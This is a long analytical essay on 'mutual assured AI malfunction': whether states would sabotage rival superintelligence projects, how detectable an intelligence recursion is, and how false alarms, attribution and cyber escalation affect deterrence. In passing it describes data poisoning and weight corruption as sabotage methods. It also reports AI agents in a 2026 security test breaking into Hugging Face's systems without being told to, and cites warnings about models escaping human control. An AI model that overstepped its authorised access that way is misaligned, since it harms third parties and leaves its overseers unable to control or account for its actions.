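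A state could still attack on the lower rungs without believing that superintelligence would be decisive. Governments already hack each other for ordinary advantage, and China might well try to slow an American project just to keep up. But a state would need to believe it strongly before launching missile strikes on a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. They add that it might do so to prevent a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion was plainly under way. They compare this to the United States risking nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

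### What China appears to believe

Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to these dangers as American ones. Some recent support comes from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that humans don't expect and could even threaten human survival.

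In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that people may read the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst". Qing Yuan also doesn't call for AI development to slow down.

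The journal's website had carried a similar warning in July, after OpenAI models taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) treated loss of control as a real risk, and blamed the United States for letting the market lead and giving too little attention to safety. Someone who believes this has reason to worry about American AI projects even if they don't expect an American conquest.

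Fear of domination is harder to find in these essays. Qing Yuan complains that a few developed countries own 87 percent of large AI models, and criticises export controls, but mainly because poorer countries miss the benefits and have little say in the rules. The essay contains nothing about an enemy using a superintelligence it controls to subdue China. Qing Yuan recommends international cooperation, beginning with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. A party journal is unlikely to publish plans to sabotage American datacenters, so this omission is only weak evidence that the government doesn't fear domination.

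Other reports suggest that Chinese leaders have more immediate worries. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that in September 2026 China dismissed American talk of extinction as "fearmongering", and that Beijing was more concerned that people would use AI to tear society apart. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now expect artificial general intelligence but not superintelligence. That may be a recent change. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) recalls that several experts long insisted that China didn't take even artificial general intelligence very seriously.

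So there is stronger evidence that China's government fears losing control of AI than that it fears American domination. Either fear could motivate sabotage, but a government that mainly fears losing control also has to worry about its own AI, and it may find an agreement more useful than an attack. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, although neither government has published much detail.

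### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, and compare each with the situation in AI.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | No single step in development is equivalent |
| Visibility | States can see missiles coming | States may hide projects or misjudge them |
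| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Surviving forces | Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows whether a victim could still retaliate |
| Effective retaliation | Retaliation almost certainly devastates the attacker | Sabotage may fail, or the victim may rebuild elsewhere |
| Secure control | Weapons don't launch themselves | AI systems may escape human control |
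| Mutual understanding | Both sides know all of the above | Few governments think in these terms |

They judge that a clear red line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding are missing for AI, and that the other three conditions are uncertain. Parts of the comparison are confused, as the defender in the comments points out. The rows on attribution and surviving forces treat AI as the weapon, but in MAIM it is the target. For example, a missile strike on a datacenter is easy to trace, even if AI can help disguise a cyberattack.

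Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence more generally, because nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on pre-emption. Under MAIM, a rival disables a project when it looks like an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. They add that the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace the sabotage to its source.

This reply deals with only part of the list. A state that plans to act first doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, but it still needs to recognise a dangerous project in time and do it enough damage, and the leader has to expect this. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the continuing American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. The example is awkward because Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer with, and the need for repeated attacks shows that the United States has failed to deter the programme.

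Pre-emption also works differently in a crisis. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike pays. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of striking in either case. The strike pays only if the gain from success is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

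If D is 100 and I is 1, the gain has to exceed about 12 when the strike's chance of success, π, is 90 percent, and 910 when π is 10 percent. Forces that can survive an attack keep π low, so each side can safely wait.

In the paper's model of the AI race, the trailing state has no such protection, so waiting is too risky for it. The model assumes that AI would give the leading state a decisive advantage, which Fearon and others doubt. But if that assumption is right, the urgency that makes a crisis dangerous also makes the trailing state's threat of sabotage more believable.

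### Is mutual recognition enough?

In their original paper, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM would stabilise relations between states without lengthy treaty negotiations. They thought states needed only to recognise their situation collectively. They proposed measures to maintain the standoff, but titled one section of the paper "MAIM Is the Default Regime".

Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that if states are rational and don't adopt cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable". They now call the default "unstructured preemption", which MAIM's proposals are meant to turn into something more stable. They still think minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties. They also argue that the danger comes from superintelligence itself and not from MAIM, since states would have a motive to attack each other's projects even if nobody had written about MAIM.

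A small game helps explain why recognition might not be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If both states hold back, each scores 3, and if both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

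The threat of sabotage could change this in two ways. It could push the lone racer's score below 3, so that a state no longer gains by racing against a rival that holds back. It could also raise the score of the state that holds back above 2, because a state that can cripple a racing rival doesn't have to race in self-defence. If the threat does both, holding back is always the better choice, and mutual recognition is enough. If it does only the first, each state will hold back only when it trusts the other to do the same, so the two governments need inspections or some other source of trust, much as Hendrycks and Khoja now say.

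Hendrycks and Khoja's statement concedes a good deal to the forecasts, since it roughly matches the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which mutual sabotage without an agreement leads to Chinese threats of war. They still disagree with the forecasts about whether the danger will push governments into an agreement in time. They call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation", because states won't hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason. The scenario partly supports this view, since the two governments eventually sign a treaty, but only after months of sabotage.

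Hendrycks and Khoja have also lowered their standard of success. They hope MAIM will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. They argue that it can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because that state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would have less left for research. In Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, DeepCent's own precautions likewise cause part of its slowdown.

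If the state hardens its project anyway and refuses to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja think its rivals will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions and can consider "sober next steps". But states also harden projects because they are afraid. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent's engineers cut the Tianwan site's outside connections before the first American cyberattack. An American government that followed Hendrycks and Khoja's advice could easily mistake this precaution for a sign of aggression.

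## Can a rival see the dangerous step in time?

A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to know when to carry out the threat. It needs to find out where the rival's datacenters are, what is running in them, and how capable the resulting AI is. In 2026 large datacenters are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to learn what goes on inside them.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

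The research institute Epoch AI uses commercial satellite images, building permits and company announcements to find AI datacenters. Its public database launched with 13 large American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered about 46 percent by December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

Modern AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside the building or on its roof. This equipment, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, distinguishes a datacenter from a warehouse. Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Construction is also visible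 from the day the land is cleared. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at just under two years for the largest sites, so a rival can have many months' notice of a new one.

Open sources show much less of China. Globaia's *The Build-out* counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 that Epoch AI was tracking, and attributes this to the limits of what outsiders can verify. Still, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one datacenter in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and names the Huawei chips it probably uses. Sites below 100 megawatts often escape notice, and some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling fans outside. Intelligence agencies have spies and better satellites, so they presumably see more than a research institute does.

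The size of a datacenter limits what can run there but doesn't reveal what is running. Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a site, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power under secret contracts. Epoch AI also thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading AI companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its chips without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

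*Are you secretly training AI?* (Cankaya, 2024) explores ways to detect covert training, but these might miss an intelligence recursion. Much of a recursion would consist of thousands of copies of a finished model writing code and analysing experiments, which from outside would look a lot like a company running its model for customers.

Spies and hackers can learn more. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes that the leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their technology. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks China has the easier task, partly because Chinese companies work closely with a government that faces few restrictions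 on watching its own citizens. But many Chinese companies publish their models, which anyone can test.

A rival that knows which models a developer is running still has to judge how capable they are. Companies can use a new model internally before they sell it, so their products may show only what older models can do. Even developers misjudge their own systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A foreign spy who had read all of OpenAI's plans beforehand might have been just as unprepared.

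Some of the best evidence about American progress comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Chinese analysts can read the essay for free, but a secret government project would not publish this kind of information.

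### Could Beijing check Anthropic's delay?

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large amount of data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment.

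If the Chinese government wants to know whether the delay is real, satellites won't help much. It may not know which buildings Anthropic uses. The company is still doing research and serving customers, so the chips in those buildings are unlikely to be idle, and the buildings probably give off about as much heat as before.

A spy inside Anthropic, or inside a company that rents chips to it, could probably find out quickly whether a large training run had started. Without a spy, Beijing would have to rely on slower signs. It might hear that many employees had changed teams, though a new job title doesn't prove someone is doing new work. A delay in the next model's release would fit the announcement, but models come out late for many reasons, and by then the six weeks would be long over.

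Anthropic is also giving outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have. In September Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and gave METR, an American organisation, as an example of a suitable evaluator. METR's staff could probably confirm the delay, but Beijing would have to trust them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would get Anthropic's assurances to Beijing faster, but it wouldn't make them easier to check.

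The November essay gives Chinese readers some reason for suspicion, because Amodei also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Americans have doubted such promises too. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa questioned whether Anthropic's earlier call for a worldwide mechanism to slow AI was genuine. A summary from Fudan University in Shanghai says the pause in that proposal depended on effective verification and on laboratories in several countries stopping together. The former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, commenting on other slowdowns in Fortune (2026), asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

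Even with proof of the delay, Beijing would learn little about how close Anthropic was to automating its research. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

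Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. The wait is a larger concession than the postponed training run, but it is probably harder to check, because a large training run occupies many chips, while a rule about who may use a finished model leaves almost no trace outside the company.

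### Fully automated research as a red line

Hendrycks proposes an intelligence recursion as the red line. The definition is clear enough in theory, but companies are approaching the line gradually. Lifland quotes Amodei, who describes self-improvement as a broad spectrum. It runs from AI writing code to filter training data, which it has done for years, to AI systems building their own successors without any human understanding the work.

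In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for MIRI, David Abecassis expects the help that researchers get from AI to increase smoothly, so a rival may be unable to tell when a company has crossed the line into fully automated research. A company could also stay just short of that line. If AI systems did 98 percent of the work and an employee approved each experiment with a click, the research would not be fully automated, but it might go almost as fast.

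A state could draw the line earlier, at AI that can automate research. But training a model to program better usually makes it better at AI research too, so this line would catch ordinary commercial products. Abecassis adds that models can become much more capable after the main training, through further tuning or software that lets them use tools and work through long tasks. A spy who obtained the test results on the day training ended might badly underestimate the model.

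The defender of MAIM commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's critique replies that a recursion is an application of AI that rivals could discern. This answers part of the objection about later gains, because a rival doesn't need to know everything a model could do, only that thousands of copies of it are designing their successor. But the rival then has to recognise that activity, which looks like ordinary business from outside.

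A rival also needs enough warning to act. In nuclear diplomacy, "breakout" means moving from permitted activities to a bomb before anyone can respond. Abecassis fears that the breakout from acceptable uses of AI, such as automated programming, to a decisive strategic advantage could be extremely short. Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean a recursion lasting days to weeks, and reply that in most projections superintelligence comes months to years after a recursion starts.

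Nobody has observed a full recursion, so it's hard to say who is right. Deterrence depends on how much time remains once the rival has noticed. Suppose a recursion takes eight months, spies need three months to detect it, and their government needs two more to believe them and decide what to do. That leaves three months for sabotage. If the recursion takes only four months, the leader finishes before the rival has decided what to do.

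Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line can be useful without being precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that contain vague words such as "reasonable". But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat triggered by something as vague as "AGI" wouldn't work.

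However, a rival may be unsure whether a recursion has happened at all, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout and the only doubt would be whether the damage was bad enough to bring a nuclear response.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that when other communication fails, early acts of sabotage can show a state that it has crossed a line. This works only if the victim recognises the sabotage and connects it with the activity that provoked it. A company that was doing nothing unusual would learn only that somebody was hostile.

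Abecassis would prefer much earlier red lines, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacenters. These steps are far easier to see, but banning them would delay many benefits of AI, and ordinary business would soon cross the lines. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest datacenter has doubled every seven months since 2024. If that continues, the largest datacenter would cross a line set at twice today's record in about seven months, and a state would then have to threaten an attack over what might be a commercial project.

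### False alarms

Arnold argues that MAIM could fail if states can't observe their rivals' progress well enough. States can count chips and datacenters, but better algorithms or more efficient use of data may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with much less infrastructure than comparable American models needed. The model's release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

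Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and the work is spread across at least a dozen American companies, some with many sites. The spying itself could cause a crisis, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its secrets too. A state might also publish false information to make itself look further behind than it is.

The DeepSeek case shows little more than that American officials misjudged how cheaply a Chinese company could build a strong model. R1 was neither a superintelligence nor the product of a recursion, and officials learned of it because DeepSeek released it, which a secret project wouldn't do.

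Arnold worries about errors in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing programme, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss an important new design and do nothing until China had won.

False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a state suspects 100 projects, and 10 of them are in a recursion. Its intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 8 of the 10 dangerous projects (80 percent) and 18 of the 90 harmless ones (20 percent). Only 8 of the 26 alarms, or about 31 percent, are right. If the state attacked after every alarm, it would hit 18 harmless projects and still miss 2 dangerous ones.

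| Projects in a recursion | Recursions detected | False alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 10% | 95% | 20% | 35% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more likely to be real, while catching more of the recursions barely changes that chance. In the original example, the state could also wait for a second source of the same quality to raise the alarm. If the two sources erred independently, the chance that the alarm was real would rise to 64 percent. But waiting takes time, both sources would raise the alarm for only 64 percent of real recursions, and the same disinformation might fool both.

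A frightened government might attack even when an alarm has only a 31 percent chance of being right. If an attack were certain to work and a justified one had no costs, the government should attack whenever it thinks that ignoring a recursion is more than 2.25 times as bad as attacking a harmless project. A government that expects superintelligence to end its independence could easily think so.

The leading state also has to consider these errors. If its rival attacks after every alarm, the leading state faces an 80 percent chance of attack when it starts a recursion and a 20 percent chance when it doesn't. Holding back lowers the risk by 60 points, so the threat might deter it. If the false alarm rate were 70 percent, holding back would lower the risk by only 10 points, and the state would have little reason to do so. MAIM can therefore work despite many errors, as long as holding back clearly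 reduces a state's chance of being attacked.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that this danger, too, comes from the race and not from MAIM. But a government that has promised to attack any recursion is under extra pressure to act on a doubtful alarm, because ignoring it could make the promise look empty. Arnold thinks MAIM could work if states watched a wider range of signs and agreed on clearer thresholds.

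### Can a threat produce the transparency it needs?

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, instead of relying on spies alone. Abecassis calls this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a recursion it can't detect. To detect one it needs inspections, which it would get only after the threat had worked. Abecassis thinks the state would instead have to threaten things not clearly connected with dangerous AI, which would be a kind of blackmail and seems to have no precedent.

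The objection is sound for a threat such as "if you start a recursion, we will attack", but weaker for "if you keep inspectors out of that datacenter, we will attack it". The rival can see a large datacenter from space, and it will know if the owner refuses inspection. It could therefore use the threat to get inspectors into datacenters it can already see and learn more from there.

Such a threat would be less believable, though, because the datacenter is probably doing ordinary commercial work. Refusing to admit inspectors wouldn't prove much either, since a state with nothing to hide about superintelligence might still keep them out. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are so closely connected that monitoring would intrude on states' military and economic secrets.

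Suppose again that 10 percent of suspected projects are in a recursion. If all of those and half of the harmless ones refuse inspection, a refusal raises the chance of a recursion only from 10 to 18 percent. The threatening state would have escaped the circle, but it would have to be willing to bomb a datacenter that was probably harmless.

### When a clearer view makes an attack more likely

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence is more dangerous than its arrival. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps thinks that faster development could be safer if the main powers could follow one another's progress. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive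 could put itself at a disadvantage.

A rival with a clearer view of the leading state's project has less reason to attack if it sees the leader holding back, but if it sees that the leader has started a recursion, it loses the doubt that might have kept it from attacking. Better visibility therefore makes attacks more accurate, but it makes them rarer only if leaders expect to be caught and decide not to start a recursion.

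A leader can also respect the red line and still pull further ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's datacenter in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese officials can learn of such gaps without spying, and if they saw them widen every year, they might conclude that they had to act before they lost the means to stop the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja see a similar danger from Russia if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

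The leader can reason in the same way. Arnold describes a spiral in which a state expects an attack as soon as it looks close to superintelligence, and so attacks first. Inspectors could interrupt the spiral by showing that no recursion was under way, but they would do little to calm a government that feared the size of the lead itself.

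## Can an attack be traced, and will it be answered?

A government that sabotages a rival's AI project has to decide how openly to do it. If it bombs a datacenter, the victim will know who was responsible, but if its hackers quietly spoil a training run, the victim may never learn that there was an attack. Secrecy protects the government from retaliation, but a rival that doesn't notice the attack can't take it as a warning to stop.

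### Accident or sabotage?

A developer has to work out whether it was attacked before it can ask who did it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are partly random and hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. They suggest that hackers could poison the training data, corrupt the weights or interfere with the software that handles faulty chips. All of these can also go wrong without an attack, so a developer with a disappointing model may blame its own engineers.

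In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon writes that armed forces have the same problem. When a military system fails, they may not know whether an enemy hacked it or they made a mistake. Fearon thinks this could slightly favour peace if it affects both sides equally, because neither could be confident that a complicated operation would work.

A victim that is sure it was sabotaged still has to find out who did it. Investigators usually compare the attackers' code, servers and habits with those of known groups. Wildeford and Delaney think advanced AI could imitate all three. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. According to CNAS (2026), the American government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or on older methods.

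A spy in the attacker's government may know who ordered an attack, even if the hackers hid the computer evidence well. But the victim may be unable to publish the spy's information without exposing the spy, so it could be certain who was responsible and still fail to convince its allies.

It may be unclear both whether a run was sabotaged and who did it, and these doubts multiply. If one large training run in five disappointed for ordinary reasons and foreign hackers ruined one in ten, sabotage would explain only about 36 percent of the disappointing runs. If investigators were 70 percent confident that any saboteur was Chinese, the chance that China had ruined a particular disappointing run would be about 25 percent, which is a poor basis for retaliation without further evidence.

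A missile attack would be much easier to trace. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributes to the collection, thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. American sensors would probably detect the attack, and very few countries could carry it out.

### Does deterrence need a culprit?

Wildeford and Delaney count poor attribution against MAIM, while Hendrycks and Khoja think the risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it.

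One side is discussing how to deter saboteurs, and the other how to deter the state leading the race to superintelligence. Saboteurs can't be punished unless they are identified, but the threat of sabotage can deter the leading state even if it couldn't trace an attack, because it would lose its project whoever was responsible. If three rivals each have a 30 percent chance of wrecking the project, and they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66 percent. The leading state can decide that this risk is too high without knowing which rival to fear most. Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right about deterrence by denial, in which rivals threaten the project itself.

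MAIM may even work better when attacks are hard to trace. Mueller warns that threats of retaliation are unlikely to stop an attacker that expects to stay hidden. This is a problem for a government protecting its AI companies, but it also makes a rival's threat of sabotage more believable, because the rival risks less by carrying it out.

Denial can deter only if the leader knows that sabotage happens and often works, though the leader doesn't need to know who the saboteurs are. Secret attacks can make a project fail without making its owner more reluctant to try again. If saboteurs ruin two of the leader's training runs and it blames bad luck for both, it will begin the next one no more worried than before.

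An anonymous attacker also can't make a demand. If China objected to fully automated research and Russia to the size of American datacenters, an American government that knew only that somebody had attacked wouldn't know which to give up. It also couldn't get a promise that the attacks would end if it complied, so the threat would lack the reassurance that Mazarr recommends.

### Covert attacks and clear warnings

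Hendrycks and colleagues want the benefits of both secrecy and openness. They write that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge", so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. They also advise states to develop more kinds of cyberattack, partly because some "leave few overt signs of intrusion" and cause little diplomatic trouble.

The two aims are compatible up to a point. A government can advertise that it is able and willing to sabotage AI projects while keeping each operation secret. Most people know that intelligence agencies spy, for example, even if few hear about a particular operation.

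When a state escalates step by step, a rival that never noticed the early covert sabotage can't take it as a warning. If the state's hackers then shut down a power plant next to the rival's main datacenter, the rival will see an unprovoked first attack, while the attacker thinks it has already given several warnings.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet showed the operators normal readings while the machines were breaking. This gave the attackers more time, but Iran could learn nothing about anyone's resolve from the damage until security researchers exposed the worm in 2010. Iran continued to enrich uranium afterwards.

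An attacker could get round the problem by privately telling the victim that it was responsible. In *Covert Communication* (2017), Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that the United States and the Soviet Union used secret interventions during the Cold War to show resolve to each other. Their intelligence agencies could detect these interventions even when the public couldn't. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought Americans in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. Washington knew but kept quiet, partly because publicity would have created pressure for a wider war. A government that learns privately who sabotaged its AI project could likewise back down without looking weak.

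American airmen in Korea knew that someone was shooting at them. To send as clear a warning by spoiling a training run, an attacker would have to prove that it was responsible, and the proof would probably show the victim how to keep it out next time. An attacker with only one good way into a project has to choose between continuing to use it and revealing it to send a warning. The victim could also publish the attacker's message.

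### What retaliation might look like

Wildeford and Delaney fear that sabotage could lead to nuclear war. They cite the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of American nuclear policy, as declaring that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. The review's wording was vaguer. The administration said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as those on civilians, infrastructure, or nuclear forces and their warning systems. The passage doesn't mention cyberattacks or specify whether a private company's datacenter counts as infrastructure.

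In its 2022 review, the Biden administration called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons, but it kept them as a possible response to some other attacks with very severe consequences. A spoiled training run would almost certainly not meet the standard in either review, though missile strikes on several of the largest American datacenters might meet it.

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Taken at face value, the promise rules out a nuclear response even to the bombing of Chinese datacenters, but China could still respond with conventional missiles or cyberattacks. An American president also couldn't be sure that China would keep the promise in a war it was losing.

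Mueller argues that damaging the attacker's AI projects in return, the obvious response below the nuclear threshold, may not deter a state that is losing the race. Such a state might welcome the exchange because it would lose less than the leader. The leading state therefore has to threaten something its rival values more than its AI projects, but larger threats are harder to believe. Mueller mentions two ways to make them more credible. A government can make public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon, or it can put valuable facilities near cities, so that an attack looks more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend remote datacenters to spare civilians if an attack comes, though this would also make a strike less risky for the attacker.

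How much attribution matters to a potential saboteur depends on the stakes. Attacking pays if the expected gain exceeds

(chance of being traced) × (chance that the victim retaliates) × (harm from retaliation).

If an attacker would gain 10 from sabotage and lose 50 from retaliation, and the victim retaliates against 80 percent of the attackers it identifies, the attack is worthwhile whenever the chance of being traced is below 25 percent. A government that expects to lose its independence to a rival's superintelligence might put the gain at 100, and it would then attack even if it was certain to be traced. Better attribution can deter opportunists but probably not a desperate government.

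The formula leaves out the cost of the attack. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI projects would cost very little, so a government has little reason not to try them even if they will probably fail. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage. A saboteur that cannot lose much time to its rival may therefore have to accept a higher risk of discovery.

The victim may also punish the wrong country. Under pressure to respond to an attack it can't trace, the American government might punish the most likely suspect. If it blames China for Russian attacks, China faces punishment however it behaves and has less reason to hold back. Russia might hope for this, since a conflict between the two leaders in AI would slow them both. Cold War strategists worried about "catalytic war", in which a third country draws two great powers into fighting each other, and hard-to-trace sabotage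 would make such a war easier to start.

### Do cyberattacks lead to war?

States have hacked one another for decades, and these attacks have rarely led to anything worse. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists*, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness (2014) collected known incidents between 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of the pairs had attacked each other in cyberspace, and most of the attacks were mild. In a later book with Benjamin Jensen, *Cyber Strategy* (2018), they found that only about one operation in twenty won a concession.

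If AI projects are like other targets, cyberattacks on them probably won't start a war or persuade anyone to stop racing, which counts against both views of sabotage. The race would most likely continue with both sides somewhat slower, much as it does during the long months of mutual hacking in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

For *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to hypothetical attacks that did comparable damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional one. If presidents feel the same way, hacking a datacenter could provoke a weaker response than a missile strike that did as much damage. But members of the public answering a survey have no intelligence briefings or generals to advise them,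 and they don't face the consequences of a real decision.

The past may be a poor guide to attacks on a superintelligence project, partly because governments have mostly chosen operations that were unlikely to cause a crisis. An essay in Just Security, an online journal on national security, describes cyberspace as an arena of continuous, low-intensity competition in which states usually keep their operations below the level of serious escalation. The record therefore shows how governments respond to attacks designed to be tolerable. An attack meant to cripple a rival's most important project might get a very different response.

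Hackers have also been less capable than people expected. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber weapons have rarely had broad, lasting effects. Attackers couldn't predict what their operations would do, struggled with complicated secrecy rules, and had too few experts to mount sophisticated attacks on a large scale. AI agents could plausibly supply much of the missing expertise, in which case we could infer little about future attacks from the mild consequences of past ones.

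An analysis in Lawfare is more reassuring. It argues that defensive AI works better for large organisations because they have more data about their own networks, so AI should help the defence most where the stakes are highest, and calm conflict between states. Its evidence runs only to early 2025, before the incidents of 2026. But it also acknowledges that as attacking gets harder, states may save their efforts for one dramatic strike, with a higher risk of unintended escalation. A trailing state that expected to lose the race within months would be under pressure to make such a strike.

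In MAIM, the attacker fears for its survival, but the victim decides whether to retaliate. A leading state that has lost six months of work still has its army, its economy and most of its researchers, so it can usually do better by rebuilding than by going to war. The targets of past cyberattacks were in a similar position, so their record of restraint may be a fairly good guide to how the victim would respond. It is a much weaker guide if the victim thinks that the delay will let its rival win, or that the attack is the beginning of a war. The essay in Just Security notes that the United States used cyber operations alongside military force in Iran and Venezuela, so a government whose datacenters suddenly shut down might reasonably fear that a military strike will follow.

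The evidence gives some reason to expect restraint after covert sabotage and minor cyberattacks, but it is almost no help in predicting the response to missile strikes on a nuclear power's AI projects. Neither the United States nor China has ever tested how the other would respond to such a strike.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

Attribution became harder in 2026 because AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, though nobody had told them to attack those organisations. An investigator can now trace an attack to the computers it came from, and even to the company that owns them, and still be wrong about whether anyone intended it.

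The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how confusing it can be to trace an attack. Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack. The company had records of more than 17,000 actions but couldn't tell which model was behind them, and it reported the attack to the police. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI got in touch the following day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers.

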